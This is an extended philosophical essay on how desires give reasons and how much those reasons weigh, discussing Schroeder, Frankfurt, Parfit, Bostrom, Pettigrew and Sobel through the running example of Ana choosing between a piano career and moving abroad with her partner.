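Schroeder illustrates this with reasons for belief. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle. This is a fairly good reason to believe he stole it. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin, Tim. Tim's existence is a reason to place less weight on what you saw, though it doesn't show that Tom is innocent. If their mother says Tim is in Bangkok, you have a reason to place less weight on the possibility that you saw Tim. If she is a notorious liar, you should discount what she says. Eventually there are no more such considerations, and Schroeder thinks the weight of your original evidence is then settled.

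In his book he gives a more formal account. It doesn't assign numbers to reasons, since some reasons can't be compared and some overlap, so that counting both would count the same thing twice. It ranks sets of reasons instead. Write R ≻ S to mean that set R is weightier than set S. Schroeder wants to say that:

- R ≻ S if and only if it is correct to place more weight on R than on S in deliberation.
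- It is correct to do something if and only if the reasons for doing it ≻ the reasons against doing it, counting only reasons of the right kind.

Substituting the second principle into the first implies that R is weightier than S just when the reasons for placing more weight on R are weightier than the reasons for placing more weight on S. This is circular because "weightier" appears on both sides. Schroeder tries to avoid the circle with a separate recursive definition of the ranking, meant to make both principles true.

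*Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) raises two problems for that definition. One is that the definition is vacuous because it fails to produce a substantive ranking. According to the paper, technical changes might fix this, but they would be hard to motivate. The other problem is that how much weight a person should place on a consideration depends on the context of her deliberation, while the general weight of her reasons does not. For instance, a firefighter in an emergency might be right to ignore a real reason against going in because thinking about it would take too long. If so, the weight she should place on a reason can differ from the weight it has.

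It is also unclear how much of the Humean theory survives on Schroeder's view. The reviewer of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, on this view, people have reasons to do almost anything, and the strength of their desires doesn't determine how to weigh those reasons. The passions then become "masters who offer little or no guidance". Schroeder insists that the weight of a reason is a normative matter, which depends on how much weight people ought to place on it. But to decide whether someone has a reason at all, he asks only what she in fact wants, not what it would be correct for her to want. The reviewer finds this asymmetry difficult to understand, and it does seem to need a defence.

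### Defences of proportionalism

The same reviewer argues that Schroeder can't reject proportionalism while keeping the rest of his view. On Schroeder's account, an act promotes a desire only if it makes the desired outcome more likely than it already is. Suppose you already have a 50% chance of getting what you want. You have a reason to do an act that would raise this to 51%, but no reason to do one that would lower it to 49%, so you must have more reason to do the first. It would be strange if this ranking reversed when the background chance was 40%. So you should always have more reason to do the act that better promotes the desire, at least if nothing else is at stake.

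This seems right for choices about how to fulfil a single desire. But it only shows that the ranking of reasons should match the ranking of probabilities. It doesn't show that doubling the probability doubles a reason's weight, or how to compare reasons from different desires.

The reviewer suggests that Humeans should start from preferences when comparing different desires. Someone can want to avoid both waterboarding and death, and these two desires alone don't determine which she has more reason to avoid. But if she prefers waterboarding to death, the natural Humean conclusion is that she has more reason to avoid death, because her preference already includes the comparison. Daan Evers defended a similar view, which he calls preferentialism, in 2014. He argues that Schroeder hasn't refuted proportionalism but that it has a problem, and that a better version would let the agent's preferences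 determine the overall strength of her reasons.

Preferentialism has an important advantage for anyone who doubts that desires have a single kind of strength. A theorist needs to know only how Ana ranks the two lives, not whether her craving for one is more intense than her commitment to the other. But Ana hasn't ranked them yet, and she will presumably consider her reasons when she does. She can't use the resulting preference to work out how much those reasons weigh.

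A ranking may also leave out part of what matters. Makins (2023), in *The balance and weight of reasons*, argues that preferences reflect both the balance and the weight of a person's reasons, much as probabilities reflect the balance and weight of evidence. If so, it is less natural to think that reasons get their strength from preferences. Preferentialism also doesn't solve the problem raised by Lucille, since she could prefer a career in axe-murder to every alternative.

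Rieder (2016), in *Why I'm still a proportionalist*, argues that because proportionalism is the intuitive view for Humeans, they should give it up only if it faces a serious problem or there is a better alternative. He thinks Schroeder has shown neither. The difficulties with Schroeder's replacement support Rieder on the second point, but he is less convincing on the first. Lucille's case looks like a serious problem for anyone who doesn't already accept the Humean theory, and a Humean who keeps proportionalism has to accept that a sufficiently single-minded Lucille ought to sharpen her axe.

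Parfit's critical version can avoid this problem, since it allows that Lucille's desire is irrational and gives her no reason. But someone who accepts this solution no longer judges desires only by their strength. Proportionalism seems most plausible in cases like Ronnie's, where little is at stake except what people like. Even there, Ronnie would presumably enjoy the party more if he had a stronger desire to dance, so his enjoyment, rather than the strength of his desire, could make his reason weightier.

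### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt's unwilling addict has an intense urge to take heroin and wishes she didn't. If a desire's strength is its intensity or its power to make someone act, her strongest desire may be to take the drug. Yet most people, including Frankfurt, think she has more reason not to. According to Reitsma, Frankfurt holds that the weight of a reason depends on where it comes from, and that a person's weightiest reasons usually come from what she cares about or loves.

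Frankfurt explains this partly through higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The addict wants heroin, but she also wants not to want it. She identifies with her desire to stay clean, and in that sense it is more truly her own. Identification requires only that she has higher-order desires she is satisfied with, meaning that she has no persistent desire or intention to get rid of them. She doesn't have to judge that staying clean is objectively good.

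A present-aim theorist could reach the same verdict without appealing to a hierarchy of desires. The addict presumably wants to be healthy, to control her own life and to spend time with her family, and these desires may together outweigh her craving. But if she lacks them, perhaps because she is lonely, already ill and has little else she wants to do, her desires could on balance favour taking the drug. An appeal to her higher-order desire would still count against taking it, and so would a critical theory that gives no weight to desires she wishes she didn't have.

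### The mother's impulse

Gary Watson describes a mother who feels a sudden impulse to drown her baby while bathing him. She obviously shouldn't act on it, and every theory discussed so far can explain why, since she loves the child and would suffer terribly if she killed him. The harder question is whether the impulse gives her any reason at all. If every desire gives a reason, then she has some reason to drown her child, and slightly less reason on balance to keep him safe than she had before the impulse. Frankfurt calls the idea that she has even a very weak reason "preposterous". He imagines having a similar impulse to kill his son, and says he would have no reason to shoot the boy just because doing so would probably kill him.

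Schroeder could treat this like the claim about eating your car and say that the mother has a reason, but one so weak that it sounds false to say she has it. This answer may be the best a Humean can give if all desires give reasons, though many parents would probably not find it good enough.

Subjectivists hold that every reason comes from a desire. Reitsma thinks they don't have to accept that every desire gives a reason, because the first claim doesn't imply the second. He distinguishes "trumping" a desire, where other reasons outweigh the reason it gives, from "silencing" it, where it gives no reason at all. The mother can admit that she feels an impulse and still silence it by refusing to count it in favour of anything.

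On Reitsma's account, a personal ideal allows her to do this. She cares about being a good mother, and good mothers don't treat violent impulses towards their children as reasons. He divides deliberation into collecting reasons and then weighing them. An ideal like hers includes rules about what to collect, and he calls these rules norms of rational impotence. A pacifist might have a similar rule about his desire for revenge. The rules have authority for the mother because she cares about the ideal, so her reasons still depend on what she wants.

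Objectivists offer a simpler explanation. On Susan Wolf's view, which Reitsma discusses, a desire gives no reason if its object is objectively bad. An urge to stick a finger in goo might give a small reason, but vengeful impulses would give none. This explains the mother's case even if she has no ideal of parenthood. Reitsma's account does not, because a mother who had the impulse but didn't care about being a good mother would have no norm that excludes it. His view shows how a subjectivist can agree with the loving mother, but not that every mother in her position should agree.

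### The regress objection

Watson also objected that the higher-order desires in Frankfurt's hierarchy are still just desires, so it isn't clear why they should have authority over the rest. If the addict's desire to stay clean needs support from a second-order desire, the second-order desire seems to need support from a third-order one, and so on.

Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction is one way to stop the regress. The addict doesn't need a third-order desire if she has no wish to change her second-order one. But people can lack such a wish because they are exhausted or have never thought about it. It is hard to see why merely not wanting to change a desire should give it authority.

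Reitsma's account doesn't require an endless series of higher-order desires, since the mother's ideal gets its authority from her caring about it. Subjectivists think justification has to end with some basic desire, and he thinks it can end with this one. But her impulse is a basic desire too, so he needs to explain why caring about an ideal allows her to disregard the impulse, and not the reverse.

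Part of Reitsma's answer is that the person's other ruling passions have to support the ideal, or at least not count significantly against it. He considers a man with no athletic talent who adopts an ambitious athlete's gruelling routine and suffers for it. If the ideal prevents the man from achieving other things he cares about more, he has a strong reason to abandon it or make it less demanding. This is a sensible limit on ideals, but it relies on comparing how much he cares about different things, so it still requires some notion of strength, even if that isn't the intensity of a craving.

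Ana might have an ideal of this kind. Suppose her parents taught her that a serious musician never puts a love affair before her work, and she has come to care about being a serious musician in that sense. On Reitsma's account, the ideal could require her not to consider her desire to move at all when she deliberates, however strong that desire is. But she also loves her partner, and this love may be as much a ruling passion as her commitment to music. If so, it gives her a reason to question the ideal, and she still has to decide which of the two she cares about more.

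## Lifelong desires, and desires that change during a life

If lifelong desires deserve special weight in our choices, it is probably not just because we have had them for so long. Ana has wanted to be a concert pianist since she was six, but she has also wanted warm feet every winter since then, and she wouldn't arrange her life around keeping her feet warm.

### What a lifelong desire might be

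When people talk about what someone has wanted all her life, they may have in mind any of several kinds of desire that philosophers have described. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls a preference global if it is about some part of a person's life considered as a whole, or about her whole life. Other preferences are local. Ana's wish to lead a musician's life is global, while her wish to get through this morning's scales is local. A global preference can be new, as when someone who has just heard a frightening diagnosis decides how she wants the rest of her life to go.

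Bernard Williams was interested in which desires give a person reason to go on living. As Mitchell-Yellin explains in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Williams distinguished conditional desires, for things a person wants given that she will be alive, from categorical desires, which settle whether she wants to be alive at all. Most people want a roof over their heads only if they will be around to need one, whereas someone who wants to finish her book may want to stay alive to finish it. Elsewhere, Williams used the term "ground projects" for the projects that do most to give a person's life its meaning. A person who lost all of hers may feel that she might as well have died.

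In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that a person's good depends on her rational plan of life, roughly the plan she would choose after careful deliberation with full knowledge of the relevant facts. Such a plan puts her aims in order and fits them together, but leaves later details open. Desires can last a lifetime without fitting together in any plan. For example, someone might always have wanted both to be an astronaut and never to leave Dublin.

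In Frankfurt's sense, someone who cares about something also wants to go on wanting it, and would be inclined to do something about it if she noticed her desire fading. Ana may care about music in this sense, but she could also have kept wanting the career for twenty-four years out of inertia.

A new desire can have all of these features except duration. Ana may want to spend the rest of her life with her partner, which is a global desire. This desire may also be categorical, and she may dread the thought of no longer loving this person. If so, her new desire has most of the features that made her lifelong one seem special.

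### The Addiction case

Parfit's main argument for counting only global preferences is about what is good for a person. On what he calls a summative theory, how well her life goes depends on the total of her fulfilled desires minus her unfulfilled ones, each weighted by its intensity.

Suppose you accept such a theory, and Parfit tells you that he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. He will give you ample supplies of the drug, so this needn't worry you. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

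Most people would rather not have Parfit make them addicted, and would regret it if he did. But this preference might not be very strong. You might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and find it a nuisance to carry the drug around. Suppose that each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 9 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Fulfilling the first and frustrating the second adds 7 to your total each day, or 102,200 over the 14,600 days in forty years. The summative theory therefore implies that Parfit has done you an enormous favour. He finds this implausible, and so will most readers.

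A global theory implies that he has harmed you. You preferred not to become addicted, and now you would prefer to be cured. These are your only preferences about the addiction as a whole. The theory doesn't count each morning's desire separately, because you already took those desires into account when you formed your global preference.

A summative theorist could try to reach the same verdict by ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire. If the desire doesn't count, her pain can't be bad for her. This objection also seems to apply to a present-aim theorist who gives no weight to desires that a person wishes she didn't have.

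Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends summative theories. He doubts that the Addiction case is possible. If you strongly want an injection, know that you are having it and go on wanting it throughout, you will surely enjoy it. Parfit accepts that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it. If the injections are pleasant, the drug is like a morning coffee that you love and never run out of. You would still prefer not to be addicted, but Heathwood compares that preference to an aversion to harmless pleasures caused by a severe religious upbringing. If someone can't get rid of the aversion, she is better off enjoying those pleasures anyway.

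This is a good reply to Parfit's version of the case, but a small change to the case would avoid it. Suppose you woke each day with a strong desire that your pulse reach exactly 71 before noon, and it always did, but you never noticed. You would get no pleasure from this, and it is hard to believe that enough of these mornings would give you a wonderful life.

Parfit also compares fifty years of extremely high quality with an endless life that is barely worth living. On a summative theory, the endless life is eventually better, because its small daily fulfilments add up to more than the fifty years contain. Parfit would prefer the fifty years and thinks they would be the better life. Heathwood answers that a life twice as long, with each year 95% as good, would be better than the fifty years, and that repeating this change would produce a better life still. After ninety such steps, each year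 is only about a hundredth as good as at the start. If every step is an improvement, the final life is better than the first. He adds that someone who thought this through would also globally prefer each longer life, so an appeal to global preferences doesn't help Parfit. Many people will still find it easier to doubt that every step is an improvement than to doubt that the first life is better than the last.

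Heathwood's complaint about Parfit's definition is harder to answer. Each morning's injection is also a part of your life, and you could easily consider that part as a whole. Few desires seem bigger than the hope of having a certain career, but that hope isn't about your whole life. So it is unclear whether Ana's desire to be a pianist is global in Parfit's sense. The natural solution is to ask instead which of the two lives she would prefer as a whole.

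Ana can't answer that yet, and she might be glad of whichever life she went on to lead. Parfit considers a smaller case, in which he can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear* and would never regret either choice. He suggests that staying in gives him a better evening if he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone to the party. This seems right for an evening, but it means that even a global theory sometimes has to compare the strength of a person's preferences, including those she would have only if she chose differently.

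### Three arguments for their authority

Defenders of lifelong desires often say that these desires express who someone is. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, distinguishes a person's central concerns, which partly constitute her identity, from her peripheral ones. He wants to explain why getting what she wants should matter to her in particular. Her central concerns are her own, but the desires she would have if she were perfectly informed and experienced might belong to someone she barely recognises.

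Richard Arneson objects that being entrenched doesn't make a desire any better. A man whose grandfather taught him to hate the neighbours may have built his whole character around the feud. His desire for revenge expresses who he is as well as any desire could, but that gives him no obvious reason to burn down their barn. At most, the desire's central place in his life explains why giving it up would be so hard.

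A career may also not be central to identity. Mitchell-Yellin cites studies suggesting that when people judge whether someone is still the same person, they rely more on moral traits than on any other psychological or bodily characteristic. If Ana gave up the piano but stayed as honest and kind, her friends would probably think of her as the same Ana. But these studies are about how people judge identity, and Ana might reasonably care about aspects of herself that her friends would hardly miss.

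Williams's work suggests a different argument. If categorical desires give a person her reason to go on living, she seems to have a special reason to protect them, because without them she would have no reason to want a future in which to fulfil her other desires.

But new attachments could also give her something to live for. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all of these desires, leaving him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, which are much easier to get. If all he needs is some set of desires that gives him a reason to go on living, the new desires would do just as well as his current ones.

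Michael St Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, discusses a more appealing pill. It would make Arneson want only to learn about the world, and he would abandon Sam and read science happily for the rest of his life. He has no false beliefs about any of this. His life would have been very good without the pill, but it would be even better with it on every general measure of subjective wellbeing, including how fully his desires are satisfied. St Jules thinks taking the pill could still be worse for Arneson if he would prefer to honour his existing attachments.

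An opponent might say that Arneson is neglecting the attitudes of his future self, like a young man who refuses to save for retirement. St Jules replies that the young man will grow old whether or not he saves, but Arneson will have the new attitudes only if he takes the pill, so he neglects nobody's attitudes by refusing it. St Jules therefore favours preference-affecting views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy them.

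One could instead say that lives with such different desires cannot be compared. St Jules finds this unsatisfying, because we would then have no reason to stop someone from slipping Arneson the pill. As Arneson put it, if a friend took one by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake.

Heathwood considers a similar offer of a new city, new friends and a new career, with a drug that makes you want them all. He believes this life would be better for you if it fulfilled more of the desires you would have in it, but that turning it down isn't irrational. He objects to judging every option by a person's actual desires. On that view, someone who is mildly content with her usual food, and has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine she would love, would be better off never trying it. St Jules might answer that she already wants to enjoy her meals. That answer seems less promising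 for someone deciding whether to become a parent, because parenthood may change what she wants at a much deeper level.

Even if St Jules is right, his argument supports keeping the attachments a person has now, however recently she formed them. Because Ana loves her partner now, the argument gives her a reason to refuse a pill that would make her forget her partner, just as it gives her a reason to refuse one that would make her forget Schubert.

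Long projects are perhaps the most practical argument for lifelong desires. A concert musician has to practice for many years before she gets paid to perform, and if she reconsidered her career every time she wanted something else more, she would never finish learning the repertoire. So it makes sense for Ana not to reconsider hers every week. But that doesn't mean she should never reconsider it, and it would be strange for a plan she made at six to bind her at thirty.

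Parfit, in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a more attractive example of binding oneself. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent even if he later asks her to, and tells her to think of the man who asks as only his "later self". Years later he does ask, and she may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married.

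Many readers will sympathise with her, but this may be because they admire his ideals. If the young man had been a miser who feared becoming generous, the promise would seem much less binding. And if six-year-old Ana had made her mother promise never to let her stop playing, nobody would think her mother should keep the promise.

Dividing a life into successive selves also gives early aims less support than it may seem to. Parfit speaks of successive selves when the psychological connections between two stages of a life are weak, but he thinks that weak connections also make past commitments less binding. He finds it plausible to say that a person can bind only her present self. If Ana at six is someone else, it is harder to see why Ana at thirty should do what the six-year-old wanted.

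### Past and future desires

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) offers a more general reason to give weight to what a person wanted at six, or will want at sixty. Nagel argued that reasons normally don't depend on what time it is. If you will have a reason to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, you have a reason to start learning it now, even if you don't yet care how the trip goes. He thought that someone who denied this was failing to see the present as just one time among others in her life. If this is right, it is natural to think that when a person has a desire shouldn't affect how much it counts.

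That works well for Italian, but it has surprising implications for past desires. Parfit sets aside desires that are conditional on their own persistence. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to only if you still feel like it then. Other desires have no such condition. Suppose that for fifty years Parfit's two strongest desires are for Venice to be saved and for him to help save it, whether or not he later stops caring about it. He pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. He has only a few years to live, so if strength and duration both count, his present and future desires may weigh less than the desires he had for fifty years. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to pay and never will again.

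A defender of temporal neutrality could say that people may ignore a past desire if they lost it by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. But people often lose desires without changing their minds in this way. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he would later stop wanting it. He no longer wants to be a poet, though he thinks poetry is as worthwhile as he did then. It is hard to believe that he ought to be writing poems now.

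In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper raises some doubts about Parfit's case for the conclusion that past desires count for nothing. The University of Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-being* reports that some desire theorists, including H. E. Baber, think fulfilling a past desire can still benefit a person if the desire wasn't conditional on its own persistence. The speaker argues that these theorists must give up this view.

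Unlike the poet, Ana still wants to be a pianist. But the poet's case makes it harder to see how twenty-four years of wanting this could add weight to her present desire. If she stopped wanting the career tomorrow, without thinking any less of it, those years presumably wouldn't give her a reason to pursue it. So they don't seem to matter independently of what she wants now. Perhaps they matter only when combined with a present desire, but someone who thinks so needs to explain why.

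Future desires are harder to dismiss, because we usually think it is foolish to ignore them. Nagel's example is a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. He could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and keep his options open. But if he is convinced that his future values are worthless, he may refuse to give them any weight now. Parfit thinks that a person in such a case must give priority to the values she now accepts. It would be odd for the young man to avoid signing a petition only because it might embarrass him in middle age, when he will hold opinions he now despises.

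Someone might object that people grow wiser with age. Parfit answers that if you can predict a particular change of mind and think it will be for the better, you have in effect already changed your mind. And people don't always grow wiser; he notes that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their selected poems.

Nagel's argument therefore seems strongest for comforts and tastes. If Ana will want quiet evenings at sixty, she should take that into account now. But if she expects to think at sixty that concert careers are vain, she first has to decide whether that opinion would come from wisdom or just fatigue.

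### Multiplying strength by time

Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* gives the most detailed argument that desires count for more the longer people hold them. He asks how much ethical weight satisfying a desire has, assuming for the sake of argument that it has some. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice spends her whole life wanting a certain wall to be yellow. Bob spends his first hour wanting it to be blue and his second wanting it to be green. The desires are equally strong and well informed. Long after both have died, you have to paint the wall a single colour.

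If duration is irrelevant, all three colours are equally good, because each would satisfy one desire. Bostrom objects that yellow would satisfy Alice completely, while blue or green would only half satisfy Bob, so treating them as equally good would give Bob more weight than Alice. One could reply that Bob has two desires and Alice has one, but then he gets more weight just for being fickle. And if his favourite colour drifted gradually from blue to green, he would have infinitely many desires.

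Bostrom concludes that a desire's weight is proportional to how long the person has it, other things being equal. He divides lives into one-minute segments and adds up the weight of the desire in each:

DSV(*P*) = Σ *R*(*P*ᵢ)

Here DSV(*P*) is the value of *P*'s being true, so far as desires are concerned, and *R*(*P*ᵢ) is the weight of the desire for *P* in segment *i*. That weight depends on the desire's strength and perhaps on how well informed the desire is. If each segment has a weight of 1, yellow gets 120 and blue and green get 60 each. When a desire's strength stays constant, the sum is its strength multiplied by its duration.

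Suppose that Ana's desire to be a pianist has had a strength of 4 for twenty-four years, and her desire to move abroad has had a strength of 9 for one year. Multiplying strength by years so far gives 96 for the piano and 9 for the move. But Ana is only thirty and may live for a long time yet. If future years count too, the result depends on how long each desire will last.

| Which years count | Piano | Move |
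|---|---|---|
| Years so far | 4 × 24 = 96 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| The next 40 years, if both desires last | 4 × 40 = 160 | 9 × 40 = 360 |
| All years, if both last | 4 × 64 = 256 | 9 × 41 = 369 |
| All years, if the desire to move lasts only 10 more | 4 × 64 = 256 | 9 × 11 = 99 |

If Ana counts her whole life, and both desires last equally long from now on, her desire to move will outweigh her desire to be a pianist after about seventeen and a half years. So her decision may depend less on how long she has wanted to be a pianist than on how long she will stay in love. Her choice could also affect how long each desire lasts. She might stop wanting to move soon after she refused to go, or stop missing the piano soon after she left.

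Bostrom gives an unusual argument against ignoring desires because they are in the past. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether a distant event has already happened. If only present and future desires counted, your obligations to someone else might depend on how fast you were travelling relative to her, and you could escape them by travelling in a fast spaceship. This seems less relevant to what Ana has reason to do, since she can know what she wants now without comparing her time with anyone else's. Bostrom allows that the present-aim theory is a contender as an account of individual rational choice.

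Bostrom also tests his principle on Simbad, a sailor who always wanted a burial at sea but decided in his last week that he would rather lie beside his wife. The principle seems to favour burial at sea. Bostrom points out that Simbad's late desire may have been better informed, or that he may have wanted a fitting end all along and only realised in his last week what that would be. If we rule out such explanations, many people would still bury him beside his wife, but Bostrom accepts that someone who wants only to maximise desire-satisfaction should bury him at sea.

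Bostrom measures duration in subjective time. Otherwise someone who wanted to be king could sleep dreamlessly for thousands of years and wake with an overwhelming claim to the throne. He also leans towards the view that only active desires have weight, which would drastically change Ana's totals. If she has actively wanted the career for an hour a day over twenty-four years, and the move for eight hours a day over one year, the career scores 4 × 24 × 1 = 96 and the move scores 9 × 1 × 8 = 72. Her lifelong desire is now only slightly ahead, because most of the time people aren't thinking about what they have always wanted.

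More seriously, this method is a summative theory, so the Addiction case is again a problem. Suppose Ana could take Parfit's drug and have a desire of strength 9 for the injections over the next forty years, which would add 360 to her total. Her wish not to be addicted, with a strength of 2, would subtract 80. The net gain of 280 is more than the 256 that the piano would add over her whole life, so the method implies that she should give up the piano for the drug if she can't have both.

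The craving lasts only a few minutes each morning, but for most of the day Ana isn't thinking about her wish not to be addicted either. If only active desires count, the wish counts for less too. The craving's short duration would avoid the problem only if one counted the wish all day and the craving only while she feels it. Even that wouldn't help if the craving lasted all day and a pump kept fulfilling it.

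### Choosing for several selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks whose values should guide a choice when a person's values change, and treats that person as a decision theorist might treat a group whose members disagree. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but has given that up and is now committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her current values, and the police, where she would probably come to value conformity more. The police job would fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones.

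His answer is that all of a person's selves can have a say. In a project description for the University of Bristol, he compares this to combining the judgments of climate scientists about future sea levels, and proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities that a person has at different times. Ana might do this as follows:

| Self | Weight | Pianist's life | Life abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 12 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
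| Ana now | 0.4 | 6 | 7 |
| Ana at 50, after leading that life | 0.4 | 7 | 9 |
| Weighted average | | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The pianist's life is slightly better. If Ana halves the weight of her younger self and splits the rest equally between the other two, life abroad scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.85. The method clarifies what she has to decide, but most of the difficulty is now in choosing the weights. It also assumes that a 7 from Ana at fifty means the same as a 7 from Ana now, a problem Pettigrew devotes a chapter to.

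Averaging avoids one fault of multiplying strength by time, because a desire doesn't automatically gain weight with every year it lasts. But if every year's self gets equal weight, averaging ranks lives of the same length the same way as summing over the years. To keep the addict's cravings from dominating, Ana would have to score each life as a whole, which is close to Parfit's global theory.

Pettigrew considers whether past selves have a special claim on a person who now benefits from their sacrifices. This might apply to Ana, who can play as she does only because she spent her summers practising when she was twelve. But it is hard to know what she owes her twelve-year-old self. If she practised mainly because her parents insisted, she might honour that younger self better by finally doing as she likes.

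A different problem with future selves is that their approval of a choice can be misleading. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses what L. A. Paul calls personally transformative experiences, which change a person's values. Someone who has been through one may approve of the choice that led to it, but only because her values have changed. In one of Pettigrew's earlier examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. She should surely wait, even though she would be glad if she hadn't.

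In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul also argued that you can't evaluate some experiences in advance, because you can't know what they are like until you have had them. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. In a blog post on *Choosing for changing selves*, Pettigrew raises similar questions about emigrating. If Ana can't know how she would value life abroad, the 9 in her table is a guess.

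Ana could still assign probabilities to several possible values. If there is a 60% chance that she would rate life abroad at 9 by age fifty, and a 40% chance that she would rate it at 3, her expected rating is 6.6. With the original weights, the average for life abroad falls to 5.84. Paul doubts that a choice based on such estimates would be authentic. She suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. Ana knows more about a pianist's life than about life abroad, so if she chose out of curiosity, she would probably go abroad. But she would have the same reason to choose almost any life she hasn't tried, including lives with neither her partner nor a piano.

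## Whether choices grounded in desire are merely subjective

Suppose Ana tells a friend that she is going abroad because, when it comes down to it, that's what she wants. The friend says that this is merely subjective. He might be making any of three complaints:

- *Mind-dependence.* If her choice is right, it is right only because of facts about her mind.
- *Arbitrariness.* She has no reason to want what she wants.
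- *Immunity to criticism.* Nobody could ever show that she had chosen badly.

The first complaint can be true when the other two are false. Whether Ana has a toothache depends on her mind, but a dentist who gives her an anaesthetic for it isn't acting arbitrarily. A basis for choice can also be arbitrary without depending on anyone's mind. If Ana tossed a coin, the way it landed would be an objective fact but a poor reason to give up a career.

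People also make mistakes about what would serve their desires. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. A subjectivist can agree, because Parfit wants to stay alive and jumping won't help. Subjectivists can also criticise Ana if she chooses bad means to her ends, or if she follows a craving and sacrifices everything else she wants.

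Subjectivists find it harder to criticise a consistent and well-informed person for what she ultimately wants. Objectivists think such criticism is sometimes correct, and they argue for this mainly by describing people who have reasons that their desires don't explain, or desires that don't seem to give them reasons.

### The Agony Argument

Parfit's main argument against subjectivism is about pain. As Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains it, the argument is roughly this:

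1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony in the future.
2. If subjectivism is true, a person has no such reason if she doesn't care about her future agony and still wouldn't after informed deliberation.
3. There could be such a person.
4. So subjectivism is false.

This argument is harder to resist than the one about people like Liz, who don't care about morality. Many subjectivists will accept that Liz has no reason to be moral, but few would say that someone has no reason to avoid a day of torture.

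Sobel accepts the first premise and rejects the second. If agony always involved a desire for it to stop, the subjectivist would have all she needs. Parfit accepts that a sensation is agony only if the person dislikes it, and that she has no reason to dislike it, but he denies that disliking is a kind of desire. He contrasts it with the desire not to be in pain. That desire can be about next week, and she could fulfil it either by losing the sensation or by ceasing to mind it. But people can dislike only sensations they are having now, and nothing counts as fulfilling a dislike.

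Sobel replies that these contrasts only show that dislikes differ from one kind of desire, and that dislikes could still be desires of another kind. They would be the kind subjectivists should trust most, since nobody has better information about a sensation than the person having it. Even if disliking isn't a desire, it is still an attitude that people have for no reason, and Sobel thinks a theory on which all reasons come from such attitudes deserves to be called subjectivist.

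Future agony is more difficult, because a person may not care about it yet. Henry Sidgwick described such pain as "foreseen but not fore felt". Vividly imagining the pain would make most people care about it, but Sidgwick doubted that this would work for everyone, and Sobel grants the point. Sobel therefore proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, under which someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help make sure that she can get it. For example, Nagel's traveller should start learning Italian before going to Rome.

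Parfit thinks subjectivists can't appeal to such a principle. He says they can require people to deliberate carefully, but not to care about any particular thing. Sobel answers that his principle doesn't tell anyone what to want in the first place. It has implications for Ana only if she will later want something for no reason. He compares it to the requirement that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefer *A* to *C*. Subjectivists have always accepted that requirement, although it too restricts what a person can prefer.

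Nagel pressed the objection that it seems arbitrary to require people to care about their own future concerns but not about anyone else's. Sobel answers that the person whose reasons are in question exists over time, so her later concerns belong to her, unlike her neighbour's. This answer relies on a common-sense view of personal identity, so it will be less convincing to someone who agrees with Parfit that Ana at sixty may be only weakly connected to Ana now.

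Heathwood has a different worry, that a subjectivist who counts future desires gives up some of the best arguments for her own view. One of the main arguments for subjectivism is that a person's reasons must be able to move her, at least if she deliberates well. Another is that we could explain the pull of reasons by the pull of desires. But a desire that Ana will have in thirty years may exert no pull on her today, however well she deliberates.

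Sobel is willing to give up the link between reasons and motivation, and he has independent grounds for doing so. Suppose an ignorant person has a reason to read up on some subject. Her perfectly informed self would have no motive to read, since she would already know everything about it, and the ignorant person may have no motive yet either. If the ignorant person still has the reason, then reasons don't always need to motivate someone.

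He adds that subjectivists should give up the name if they have to in order to accept the transfer principle. On the resulting theory, every reason still comes ultimately from attitudes that people have no reason to have. The Agony Argument therefore seems to refute the simplest version of subjectivism, on which only present desires count, without showing that choices need a basis outside the mind. Sobel's principle also weakens the third complaint, because a subjectivist who accepts it can criticise an informed person for ignoring something she doesn't care about now.

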